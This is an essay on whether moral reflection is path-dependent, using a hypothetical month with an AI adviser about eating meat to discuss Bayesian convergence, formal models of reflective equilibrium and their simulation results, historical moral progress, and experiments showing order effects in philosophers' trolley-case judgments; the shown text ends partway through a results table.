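When a stranger disagrees with Anna, she can always suppose that he hasn't thought about the question much, or that he started out with worse values. It is harder for her to suppose this about herself in a rerun with a different adviser. So whoever is right, she can learn something from a disagreement between runs that she can't learn from an argument with a stranger.

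### Reasons to trust one path more

Vavova calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. Such influences are common, and many are harmless. Anna may have started talking to the adviser because it was raining. The rain has nothing to do with pigs, but it may have led her to some good arguments. A cause of a belief can also support it. White believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is evidence that the baby is a boy.

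Some paths are also better informed than others. If the other adviser told Anna that pigs feel no pain, or never mentioned what happens on farms, she has good reason to trust her own path more. She can check whether pigs feel pain without assuming anything about whether eating them is wrong.

Anna might also say that she has studied the case against meat more deeply than most meat-eaters. Cohen rejects this reply. He may have seen a deeper case for the distinction at Oxford, but he can be fairly sure that students at Harvard saw an equally deep case against it. Similarly, the other Anna had a whole month too. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) discusses the possibility that both sides have equally weighty reasons and each is just more familiar with its own. If you think this is your situation, it should immediately undermine your belief.

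Anna could instead count herself lucky. Vavova reports the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's suggestion that someone with good evidence for a belief can regard it as luck that her upbringing inclined her towards it. Vavova replies with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that the video contained subliminal messages for half of the participants, which made them read the data in a particular way, but they won't say which half you were in.

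It would be absurd to reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe that it works, so luckily I wasn't in that half," because this uses the belief as evidence for itself. But the experimenter can say that she is lucky not to have seen the messages, because she has no particular reason to think that she did.

Vavova proposes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. To judge this independently, you have to set aside the belief and the arguments and evidence for it. Cohen could have kept his confidence if Quine had been very charismatic and Ayer very boring, because students at Harvard would then have been more likely to be won over by their teacher's charm. But he thought Harvard and Oxford were about equally good, so on Vavova's view he should become less confident.

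Anna can't dismiss the other adviser on the grounds that it left her eating meat. But she could give transcripts of both months to people who don't know how either month ended, and ask them which adviser made more factual errors and which kept pressing after she had said no. If her own adviser does clearly better, she has the kind of reason Vavova asks for.

A stricter principle would require Anna to revise her belief unless she has independent reason to think that she is *not* mistaken. Vavova says that White and Adam Elga consider only principles of this kind, and that White is suspicious of them because they lead to general scepticism. Nobody can set aside everything she believes and then show that she isn't a brain in a vat.

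If the milder principle is right, the argument from the other path needs the stronger premise that Anna has some positive reason to think she went wrong, not just that she lacks a reason to prefer her own path. She would have such a reason if the two paths looked about equally good but led to opposite verdicts.

Under Vavova's milder principle, it can also be easier to treat a difference on one question as evidence of error than a difference on everything. If another adviser would have changed Anna's mind only about meat, she can set that question aside and judge the two paths by her other beliefs. If it would have changed nearly all her values, she can still compare the advisers' facts, but she has few moral beliefs left to judge with. If the doubt extends to everything she believes, the principle gives no answer.

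Often Anna won't know enough to say which path was better. Yarandi (2023) discusses what he calls gray cases, in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person then has a practical reason to do something meant to relieve the worry. Anna could go through the arguments again with another adviser. It wouldn't be a true rerun, because she can't forget the first month, but she might find out whether she still reaches the same verdict after hearing the other side's best case.

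### When reflection makes values

So far Anna has been looking for a correct verdict that she might miss. According to idealizing subjectivism, she couldn't miss it if she reflected ideally, because being the result of ideal reflection is what makes a verdict correct.

If Anna and the cattle farmer both reflected ideally and ended up with different values, a subjectivist could say that different things are valuable for each of them, and neither need have made a mistake. But if ideal reflection would lead Anna to one verdict by one path and to the opposite verdict by another, there is no single verdict she would reach. A subjectivist who wants a single answer for each person therefore needs ideal reflection to be path-independent.

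Two Annas who had read every book and heard every argument might still disagree if they had read the books in different orders, because a novel about a slaughterhouse might change how Anna reads everything after it. People's values often seem to develop this way. Someone joins a choir because her flatmate sings in it, makes friends there with a Quaker, and ten years later she is a pacifist.

A conflict between values may not come from a lack of information. If Anna can't work out from the facts she has now how much a pig's suffering weighs against a good dinner, it isn't clear why having all the facts would help.

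A subjectivist also can't easily pick out one path as the proper one, since she can't appeal to an independent truth. She could go by Anna's current opinions about how to reflect, but these may conflict too, for example if Anna trusts her feelings on some days and general principles on others. If the subjectivist instead goes by the opinions Anna would have after reflecting properly, her argument is circular, because identifying those opinions requires already knowing which way of reflecting is proper.

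Anna can still hope that the paths eventually converge. Some people think a person's "true values" only make sense if they do. On their view, your true values are the ones you would reach by reflecting in the way you would most endorse, even if the process went somewhat differently. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, but on a flat table it stops in a different place each time, and none of those places is special. If Anna's reflection is more like the table, her true values about meat are underdefined.

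Betting that the paths converge is a good bet only for people who don't yet have firm values. If the paths do converge, Anna gains something by following reflection wherever it leads. If they don't, and she has no firm values, she loses nothing, because every outcome is as good as any other. But if she already cares deeply about animals, she could lose that concern through a more or less arbitrary course of reflection.

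A subjectivist can also settle for partial agreement. Some men are clearly bald, even though there is no exact point at which baldness begins. Similarly, the idealized Annas at the ends of different paths may disagree about eggs and mussels but all condemn setting fire to a cat. If Anna now sees nothing wrong with setting fire to a cat, she is mistaken by the standards of all her idealized selves. This is a reason to report how much the runs agree on each question, because a single pass or fail for the whole set would hide partial agreement.

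Path-dependence might not be a problem in principle if Anna could consult every branch, rather than only the path she happened to take. She could compare the paths and their verdicts, and might notice, for instance, that nearly all the branches that accept eating meat began with an adviser who never mentioned pigs. Nobody can list every branch, but a large set of runs would give her a rough picture of them. She would still have to decide how much weight to give each branch, and the order in which she read them might influence her judgment.

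A more existentialist response is that Anna has to choose. Knowing what she would value after each path is useful, but she doesn't have to adopt those values, even if every path leads to the same ones. If every idealized version of her turned out to be a sadist, she could refuse to follow them. This response is appealing, but if her choice settles the matter, it is harder to see how she could be wrong about her own values. People were drawn to idealizing partly because it explains how that can happen.

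A realist can use the three tests to judge whether reflection is likely to have reached the right answer. A subjectivist, who doesn't believe in an independent right answer, can use path-independence to test whether Anna's values give a single answer at all. But disagreement between runs after a month with a chatbot may just be drift, so it doesn't directly settle either question.

Tracking how the rate of disagreement changes as the reflection improves would be more informative. Suppose that 40% of pairs disagree after a month, 20% after a year and 5% after five years of careful study with good advisers. That would suggest that there is a single answer and that the early disagreement was mostly drift. If the figures are instead 40%, 32% and 31%, a subjectivist has some reason to think that the question has no single answer for Anna. A realist can accept the same figures and conclude that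 people aren't very good at answering the question, so the figures won't settle which of them is right about metaethics.

If the subjectivist is right and both verdicts are open to Anna, the existence of the other path is no longer a reason to think she made a mistake, and she can go on avoiding meat with a clear conscience. But she may still mind if the adviser's leaning determined which verdict she reached, because she would probably have wanted to choose between them herself.

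## Starting from different moral views

A researcher would run the convergence test on Anna by putting her, the cattle farmer and the lifelong vegetarian through the same month and comparing their verdicts. Mathematicians and philosophers have mostly studied idealized reasoners instead, because they can specify exactly what views these reasoners start with and how they reason. Some converge almost completely and others hardly at all.

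### When starting points wash out

The most favourable results come from probability theory. Suppose Anna and the farmer disagree about whether pigs prefer a pen with straw to a bare one. For simplicity, they consider only two possibilities, that pigs choose the straw 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Anna is 99% sure of the first and the farmer is 99% sure of the second. They then watch 100 pigs choose, and 60 choose the straw.

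Each pig that chooses straw multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each pig that chooses the bare pen divides them by 1.5. Twenty more pigs choose straw than the bare pen, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The farmer's odds go from 1 to 99 against straw to about 34 to 1 in favour, which makes him 97% sure that pigs prefer it. Anna is now almost certain, so the gap between them has shrunk from 98 percentage points to less than 3.

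In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind, known as the merging of opinions. It applies to two people who see the same evidence, update on it by Bayes' theorem and give no zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Each can be certain that, as the evidence accumulates, their predictions about future evidence will become as close as you like. Their starting probabilities can otherwise differ by any amount. But if the farmer had given the 60% hypothesis a probability of zero, no number of pigs would have raised it.

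Even this kind of agreement can be mistaken. If pigs really choose straw 55% of the time, Anna and the farmer will both end up nearly certain that the figure is 60%, because neither of them considered 55%.

The bigger problem for ethics is that the theorem is about predictions. Suppose Anna and the farmer come to agree about everything pigs do and feel, and disagree only about whether a pig's suffering matters more than a good dinner. A pig squeals just as loudly whichever of them is right, so each new observation multiplies the farmer's odds by 1 and leaves his view unchanged.

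They could treat moral intuitions as evidence. Suppose most people who visit a slaughterhouse come away feeling that the killing is wrong. Anna thinks people are more likely to feel this if the killing really is wrong, while the farmer thinks anyone who isn't used to blood would feel it either way. After enough visitors, the two could agree almost perfectly about how the next visitor will feel and still disagree about whether the killing is wrong.

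Other conditions of the theorem are also doubtful in ethics. Some people give certain moral claims a probability of zero and consider it a virtue to do so. Nobody can assign a probability to a principle that nobody has thought of yet. And the theorem describes what happens in the long run, which may be much longer than a month.

So how far the farmer moves towards Anna's view may depend on what they originally disagreed about. If he ate pork because he thought pigs didn't mind their lives, evidence about pigs could change his verdict. If he knew that they minded but thought it didn't matter, he would need some other reason to change it.

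### The problem of bad starting points

Reflective equilibrium might supply such a reason, because it involves comparing moral judgments with each other. But each person begins with their own judgments, and the method may preserve any errors in them. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made this objection in 2010. They granted, for the sake of argument, that a person who follows the method perfectly will reach a single equilibrium, but they denied that different people will reach the same one.

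Anna began to doubt whether she should eat her bacon sandwich because she believes it's wrong to kick a dog for fun. A man who sees nothing wrong with kicking dogs has no such conflict to resolve. He can quickly reach equilibrium by adopting the principle that people may do what they like with animals, which fits his judgments about both dogs and bacon.

Kelly and McGrath themselves think people should start only from judgments they are justified in holding. This might exclude the man's judgment about dogs. But then something other than reflective equilibrium has to determine which judgments are justified, so the method isn't enough by itself.

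The objection assumes that bad starting points tend to survive. That depends on how readily people give up a judgment to get a better theory, and the usual descriptions of reflective equilibrium are too vague to settle the question.

### A formal model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, describe the method exactly enough for a computer to carry it out. Their model starts with a topic, which consists of a fixed list of sentences, their negations and the valid arguments that connect them. A small example uses four sentences about killing one person to save five:

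1. It is wrong for a judge to frame an innocent person and send her to her death, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not shove a fat man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

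Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2.

A reflector's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contradict each other in less obvious ways, and she may have no view on some sentences. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as her principles. The theory's content is everything that follows from it, including the principles themselves.

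Suppose Anna accepts sentences 1, 2 and 3 and has no view on sentence 4. The model gives each combination of commitments C and theory T a score that also depends on her initial commitments C₀:

Z = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C, C₀)

The three weights α add up to 1. The three measures are:

- Account, A, is how well the theory matches the commitments. Anna gets 1 penalty point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 points for each consequence of the theory on which she has no view. If *a* is the total and N the number of sentences (here 4), then A = 1 − (*a*/N)².
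- Systematicity, S, is higher for theories that have few principles compared with what follows from them. With *k* principles and *c* sentences in its content, a theory scores S = 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*c*)².
- Faithfulness, F, is how much of her starting view survives. She gets 1 penalty point for each initial commitment that she has dropped or reversed, and none for adding new ones. If *f* is the total, F = 1 − (*f*/N)².

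In the model, Anna then keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score. Next, she keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

The comparison below covers some of the theories she could pick first, using weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Faithfulness is 1 for all of them because she hasn't changed any commitments yet.

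| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 4 | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.669 | 1 | 0.818 |

Sentence 4 scores highest, although it contradicts her view about diverting the trolley. In the second step she reverses that view and accepts sentence 4, because this scores better than keeping the view and leaving the conflict in place. The change lowers faithfulness slightly, to 0.9375, and raises account to 1, for a total of 0.994. Nothing changes after that, so she stops. She now thinks that the bystander must let the five workmen die.

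Beisbart and colleagues call this a full equilibrium state. No other combination of theory and commitments would score higher, and her commitments are exactly what her theory implies.

With weights of 0.50 for account, 0.05 for systematicity and 0.45 for faithfulness, the result would reverse, and Anna would keep all three of her original judgments and reject sentence 4. So in this model, whether reflection preserves a bad starting point depends on the weights. Beisbart and colleagues make the same point about the complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. They leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own.

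Now suppose the farmer starts with the opposite of Anna's three judgments and uses the first set of weights. He thinks the judge may frame the innocent person, the bystander must not divert the trolley, and the other bystander may shove the fat man.

 

No single sentence on the list implies all three judgments, so his first theory needs three principles, which makes it unsystematic. He drops one principle and then another, along with the commitments they supported. He ends up with the principle that the judge may frame the innocent person or the principle that the bystander may shove the fat man, and he rejects sentence 4. Which principle he keeps depends on chance, because the model breaks ties at random.

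Both outcomes are full equilibria with a score of 0.975. Anna's equilibrium would also have scored 0.975 for him, but the steps never lead him to it. Part of his problem is that the list contains no principle that favours saving the greater number. The formula for systematicity also gives the maximum score to any theory with only one principle, however little follows from it. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) discusses alternative formulas because this one has shortcomings.

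Beisbart and colleagues' own examples seem more favorable to convergence. They used seven sentences and four sets of initial commitments, one of which was inconsistent. Three of the sets led to the same equilibrium. The fourth fitted two rival theories equally well, so the reflector chose between them at random.

They also prove that the score never falls during the process, that the process always stops, and that every best-scoring state can be reached from some set of initial commitments. Kelly and McGrath could take the last result as support, because a person with a tidy set of terrible views may already hold the views the process would lead him to.

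### How often the model converges

A much larger set of simulations used 13,000 randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. The sentences were placeholders with no moral content. Each topic had two different sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 setups.

In 13,621 of these setups, the process led to at least one full equilibrium, and in 10,440 of those it led to exactly one. In the other 3,181, the same starting point led to different full equilibria depending on how ties were broken.

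For 2,444 topics, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two matched for 648 of those topics, or 27%. Repeat disagreement between full equilibria is zero for these pairs, so the other 73% disagree because they started from different views. The 648 matches are only 5% of all 13,000 topics.

Reflection brought many pairs closer together. Two sets of commitments are compatible if a person could accept both without contradiction. Among the pairs that reached full equilibria, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. But of the pairs that started out compatible, 17% became incompatible.

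Some of this improvement comes mainly from reflectors resolving contradictions in their own commitments. If a reflector's initial commitments contradict each other, they automatically count as incompatible with everyone else's, so resolving the contradictions may make him compatible with others even if he hasn't moved towards their views. On a second measure, which compares commitments sentence by sentence, similarity increased only slightly.

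The preference for systematic theories probably explains much of the agreement, because it leaves fewer theories to choose from. The more weight systematicity had, the more common compatible outcomes were. But a preference for simple theories may also be a bias that every reflector shares. Agreement that comes from this preference is evidence of moral discovery only if simple moral theories are more likely to be correct.

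Some critics worry that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. To examine this, another set of simulations took 30 topics and tried every possible set of initial commitments, 2,186 for each topic. A median of 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different ones. If two reflectors each picked one of 22 equilibria at random, they would agree less than 5% of the time, so 27% is well above chance. (This is a rough comparison, since some equilibria attract many more starting points than others.)

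In all 30 topics, however, every individual sentence appeared in some full equilibrium and its negation appeared in another. If Anna's question is like these random ones, eating meat will be wrong on one coherent outlook and permissible on another, even if there are few coherent outlooks overall. A defender can reply that people who discover such a disagreement should take it into account and keep reflecting. The reflectors in this model can't do this because they never meet.

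Freivogel and Cacean also found that the behaviour of such models depends heavily on the weights and the number of sentences, and they draw no general conclusion about how well the models perform. Treating 27% as an estimate for people would therefore be a mistake.

People may also agree about a practical question without agreeing about morality in general. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse, 2024) uses a modified version of the model to study Rawls's hope that citizens with different moral doctrines could accept the same conception of justice. Lohse ran 70,000 simulations with four doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception. On average, the reflector accepted the conception at the end of 34.7% of runs.

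The figure was 74.5% when all four doctrines implied the conception and zero when none had any connection with it. It was zero partly because nobody in the model accepts the conception at the start, and only the doctrines can give them a reason to. Similarly, a Christian, a utilitarian and a farmer who is proud of his animals might all support a ban on small cages for different reasons. They would be less likely to agree on it if their moral views had no bearing on cages.

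### Considering one case at a time

In the model described so far, reflectors survey every possible theory before choosing one. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models reflectors who consider one case at a time, as people usually do. Each case is a string of answers to five yes-or-no questions, so there are 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, and it covers every case within that tolerance of the central one.

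Some cases come with an intuition about whether the rule should cover them. If a case comes without an intuition, or with one that agrees with the rule, the reflector classifies it. If the intuition conflicts with the rule, she can change the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the decision. She never reverses an earlier classification. She is in equilibrium when she has classified every case in line with her rule.

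In the model, each reflector is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. There are 128 possible nontrivial equilibria, so two reflectors who each picked one at random would agree about 0.8% of the time.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten reflectors, who did not communicate. When the reflectors had little in common, they ended up with close to ten different equilibria on average. Groups converged much more when their members started with the same rule. Averaged over the other conditions, even the worst result for these groups showed more convergence than the best result for groups with different starting rules. This fits Kelly and McGrath's claim that different starting points prevent convergence.

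Besides sharing a starting rule, the reflectors had to consider the cases in the same order, have the same number of intuitions, agree on which features matter most and tend to resolve conflicts in the same way to reliably reach only a few equilibria. Even then, some groups diverged. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to be alike in all these ways.

A simpler version with four questions about eating an animal shows how two people who start with the same moral view can come to disagree as they reflect. The questions are whether the animal can feel pain, whether the farmer killed it young, whether it lived indoors, and whether other food is available. Anna and an identical twin both begin with the same rule about which meals are wrong. The rule covers its central case, YYYN (yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth), and any case that differs from it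 in one answer.

They then consider farmed crickets, which we can assume feel no pain. Their answers are NYYY, which differs from the central case in two places, so the rule doesn't cover them. But both twins feel that eating crickets is wrong. To make the rule cover crickets, Anna changes her central case to NYYN and her twin changes hers to YYYY. Each has changed a single answer, and neither has made a mistake.

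The next case is an old laying hen from an indoor farm, eaten by someone with plenty of other food. The answers are YNYY. This differs from the twin's new central case in one place and from Anna's in three, so the twin condemns the meal and Anna accepts it. Both classifications are now permanent and limit how the twin and Anna can change their rules later.

Surprisingly, adding more shared intuitions increased divergence, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule gave people another chance to respond differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried intuitions that followed a pattern, so that a case could seem to fall under the rule only if it had a certain feature. The pattern reduced divergence only when about a tenth of the cases or fewer came with intuitions.

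The ban on reversing earlier classifications may partly explain these results. It helps each reflector reach an equilibrium, but it also makes early accidents permanent. A real Anna could reconsider the hen and change her mind. But most of the diverging rules were not close to each other, so a few small corrections might not have brought them together.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities that reach a shared equilibrium do so largely through interaction. For example, judges follow precedents, and philosophy teachers tell students which answer to a thought experiment most people accept. Interaction may well produce more agreement than separate reflection does, but conformity could then explain the agreement.

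### History as a test

Whole societies have also started from very different moral views, and many have since moved in the same direction. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that this is evidence for moral realism. The post *Testing Moral Progress* quotes his description of the trend, which includes changes in attitudes to war, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture and colonization. He says the trend goes back millennia, has accelerated in the last two centuries and affects almost every country.

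Huemer's argument is an inference to the best explanation. He says that debunkers, who trace our moral beliefs to evolution and culture, can't explain why so many societies have become more liberal. He thinks these societies changed because liberalism is objectively correct and people have gradually come to see this.

Huemer is right that we need an explanation for why attitudes on so many issues moved the same way for so long, and why the changes fit together into one outlook. Random drift would not explain either, though people whose views had drifted at random would also look back and see progress.

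Antirealists have several explanations for moral convergence. Children absorb the values of the society they grow up in, so a change can last once it has begun. Countries have adopted similar technologies and economies, which may favour similar values. People learned from disasters such as the world wars. They also noticed inconsistencies, for example when a country that proclaimed everyone equal still kept slaves. None of these explanations requires moral truths that are independent of us.

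The acceleration in the last two centuries seems easier to explain this way. If people discover moral truths by intuition, it isn't obvious why they discovered so many of them just as railways and newspapers spread. A realist can answer that education and peace made people better at moral thinking, as better instruments helped astronomers. This is possible, but the realist's explanation then overlaps with the antirealist's, so the trend is weaker evidence for either view.

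A middle position is that people may have discovered something about their own interests, for instance that they are safer and richer in societies where people tolerate each other's religions. Some philosophers think moral truths just are truths about what it is rational for people to do given their own aims. On that view, liberalization could be a moral discovery without supporting Huemer's kind of realism, on which moral truths don't depend on anyone's aims.

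Even if these explanations all failed, it would be hard to say how many independent runs of moral reflection history contains. In the 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them had developed their customs independently. The same question applies to moral change. Brazil passed an effective ban on importing slaves in 1850, while the British navy was seizing slave ships in its waters, so Brazil and Britain don't count as two independent runs. Colonial laws, missionaries, treaties and films have also carried values from one country to another.

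This influence doesn't show that the values are wrong, since countries also copy each other's vaccines, and those work. People also sometimes resist foreign ideas for generations before accepting them for their own reasons. But two hundred countries that took most of their values from a handful of traditions provide something closer to a handful of independent runs than to two hundred.

A better test would use societies that had little contact with each other. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka issued edicts that protected many kinds of animals from slaughter, long before European countries passed laws against animal cruelty. But a few cases can't establish a trend, because someone could also pick isolated societies that became harsher. A fair test would have to include all the isolated societies with good records, and there may not be enough of them.

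On Anna's own question, even the recent trend is hard to interpret. Many countries now have laws against cruelty to animals, but the average person worldwide eats much more meat than in the 1960s. A realist may think that moral progress on animals has only just begun, while an antirealist may suspect that concern for others spreads most easily when people don't have to give up something they enjoy, such as meat.

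## Hearing the same arguments in a different order

Even if Anna and the farmer never agree, each of them might still have a verdict that doesn't depend on how the conversation went. To find out, a researcher would keep Anna's starting view and her adviser the same and shuffle the arguments. Anna passes the exact test if V(s, o, a) is the same for every order of the arguments. Four arguments can come in 24 orders and ten in 3,628,800, so nobody could try them all on people. For some formal reflectors, though, a short proof covers every order.

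### Updating by Bayes' theorem

Suppose Anna wants to know whether the pigs on a nearby farm suffer badly. She starts out 20% sure that they do, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then reads a vet's report of untreated wounds. Such a report is four times as likely if the pigs suffer badly as if they don't, so it multiplies her odds by 4. She also sees a video of the pigs playing, which is half as likely if they suffer badly as if they don't, so it halves her odds.

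| Order | Start | After the first item | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, then video | 20% | 50% | 33% |
| Video, then report | 20% | 11% | 33% |

Halfway through, her opinion depends heavily on what she saw first, but her final opinion doesn't, because 4 × ½ equals ½ × 4.

The order makes no difference even if the two items aren't independent. If two newspapers print the vet's findings in full, whichever one Anna reads first multiplies her odds by 4, and the other leaves them unchanged. In general, a Bayesian who learns A and then B ends up with the probability P(H | A and B). Learning B and then A gives her P(H | B and A), which is the same number.

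The updating rule guarantees this whether or not Anna's inputs are true. If the vet invented the wounds, Anna will still end up at 33% in both orders. If she thinks squealing is a sign of contentment, she will draw the same wrong conclusion whatever order the researcher plays the recordings in. So passing the order test is no evidence that a Bayesian reflector has discovered anything, because she would have passed it with false premises too. Similarly, a developer who noticed that a language model's answers changed with the order of the arguments could train it to be consistent without making its answers more accurate.

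### When the evidence is uncertain

Bayesian conditionalization assumes that Anna becomes certain of whatever she learns. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that leaves her unsure. If an experience changes her probability for E to *q*, her new probability for H is

P′(H) = P(H | E) · *q* + P(H | not E) · (1 − *q*).

Suppose Anna thinks the pigs are 70% likely to be content if they have straw and 20% likely if they don't. She sees two blurry photographs of the pen, one of which leaves her 80% sure that there is straw, and the other 40% sure. If she sees the more encouraging one last, she ends up 60% sure that the pigs are content (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If she sees it first, she ends up 40% sure, because the second photograph completely overrides the first.

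Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, argues that this problem comes from describing the evidence badly. "It left her 80% sure" describes how confident Anna ended up, which depends partly on how confident she was before. If she had been 95% sure of the straw, a photograph that left her 80% sure would have counted against it. Wagner instead describes each experience by its Bayes factor, the number by which it multiplies her odds. If Anna starts at even odds on the straw and the photographs multiply those odds by 4 and by 2/3, she ends up about 73% sure of it in either order.

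The same thing can happen when she learns what other people think. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider someone who gives a claim a probability of 40% and then reads a columnist who gives it 80%. Splitting the difference takes her to 60%. If she then reads a second columnist, who gives it 20%, and splits the difference again, she returns to 40%. If she reads the two in the opposite order, she goes to 30% and then to 55%. Multiplying the odds together gives 40% in both orders. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that, given some neutral assumptions, multiplying the odds is the only way of merging opinions that makes Jeffrey's rule independent of order.

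It can still badly mislead people. Two columnists who each say 80% would move the reader from 40% to 91%, even if both copied the figure from the same press release.

Wagner's result applies if each experience contributes the same Bayes factor wherever it comes in the sequence. But the post *Bayes factors* points out that the same observation can have very different factors depending on what a person already believes. Seeing something green might multiply your odds by 8 in ordinary light, but reduce them if you think the light makes green things look blue. If the adviser's first argument changes how Anna interprets the second, the second may not have a constant factor.

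### The order of adjustments in reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium seems much more likely to depend on order. Suppose Anna believes that kicking a dog for fun is wrong and that eating bacon is fine, and that she will hear two principles:

1. Hurting an animal requires a better reason than pleasure.
2. People may raise and kill animals for food, whatever their reasons for wanting it.

She accepts a new principle if she has to give up at most one judgment about a particular case, but she never gives up a principle she has accepted. If she hears principle 1 first, she accepts it, gives up her judgment about bacon, and then rejects principle 2 because it conflicts with principle 1. If she hears principle 2 first, she accepts it because it fits both her judgments, and she later rejects principle 1. Her outlook is coherent either way, but she reaches opposite verdicts on bacon.

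A less stubborn Anna could go back and compare the two outlooks. The comparison helps only if one is better by her standards, and in the simulations with random topics, the same starting point sometimes led to several full equilibria.

McPherson (2015), in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, argues that there is probably no single set of principles that a person would accept in wide reflective equilibrium. That person could consider all the relevant theories and arguments in a vast number of orders, and he thinks these very plausibly don't converge on one theory, or even on a cluster of similar ones.

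McPherson adds that updating procedures that avoid path-dependence typically have other objectionable features, and cites a 2004 paper by the philosopher Daniel Bonevac. Bayesian updating may be an example, because it has trouble with principles that nobody has thought of yet.

Arguments about method could make the order matter even more. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that our typical deontological judgments (roughly, that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results) are rationalizations of gut reactions. McPherson thinks Greene's argument fails, but is reasonable enough that anyone seeking wide reflective equilibrium has to consider it. If Anna accepts it in the first week, she may ignore her gut reactions for the rest of the month. If she first hears it in the last week, she may already have built her principles on those reactions, and those principles may give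 her a reason to reject it.

Nobody has ever been in the state these predictions describe. To support them, McPherson cites experiments in which real people considered trolley problems in different orders.

### Pushing and switching

In the best known of these experiments, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, 2012) compared how professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judged pairs of moral cases presented in varying order. Two of the cases were versions of the trolley cases from the formal model. In Switch, a bystander diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five, and in Push, he pushes a heavy man into its path. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad.

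People were more likely to give the two acts the same rating if they judged Push first:

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The last row covers 91 of the philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used pairs about moral luck (a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl) and about acts and omissions (snatching a drowning person's life vest, or failing to offer him yours). Across all three types of case, the philosophers' judgments were no more stable than anyone else's.

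The order changes people's judgments about switching but not about pushing, because they are surer about pushing. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man comes to Switch, notices the similarity and tends to condemn switching too. Someone who starts with Switch usually finds it acceptable. Consistency would then require her to accept pushing as well, but she finds it too repugnant, so she rates the two acts differently.

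The philosopher Sam Rickless suggested another explanation. People who see Switch first may mainly notice that the bystander diverts an existing threat. If they see Push first, they may notice that the bystander in Switch also does something that kills a man. On this explanation, the first case changes which features of the second stand out, and some of those features may be morally relevant.

The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. At the end of the experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them about the doctrine of double effect, which says it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is the standard explanation of why switching might be acceptable when pushing isn't. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of the philosophers who saw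 Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

When the order of the moral luck cases worked in the same direction, the gap widened to 70% versus 28%. Among philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics, it was 62% versus 29%. The non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not follow this pattern, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't see what it had to do with boxcars. The philosophers' views also shifted on a principle about moral luck, but not on one about acts and omissions.

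Schwitzgebel concludes that in cases like these, philosophers use their skill more to find principles that justify their judgments than to apply principles consistently. One reader, Jeremy Pierce, replied that finding principles that fit our judgments is a respectable way of doing ethics. This is a fair point, since reflective equilibrium requires it. But if the order in which a philosopher saw two cases determined her judgments, it also determined the principles she found to fit them, and she may take the good fit as a sign that she got both right.

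### Expertise and a forced delay

The obvious explanation is that the philosophers answered too quickly or didn't know these cases well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) with people who had graduate degrees, 497 in philosophy and 921 in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 94% had a PhD and 104 were professors specializing in ethics.

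Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to variants of each case or to different ways of describing it. They then had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or a version called Drop, in which the bystander drops someone through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

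| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
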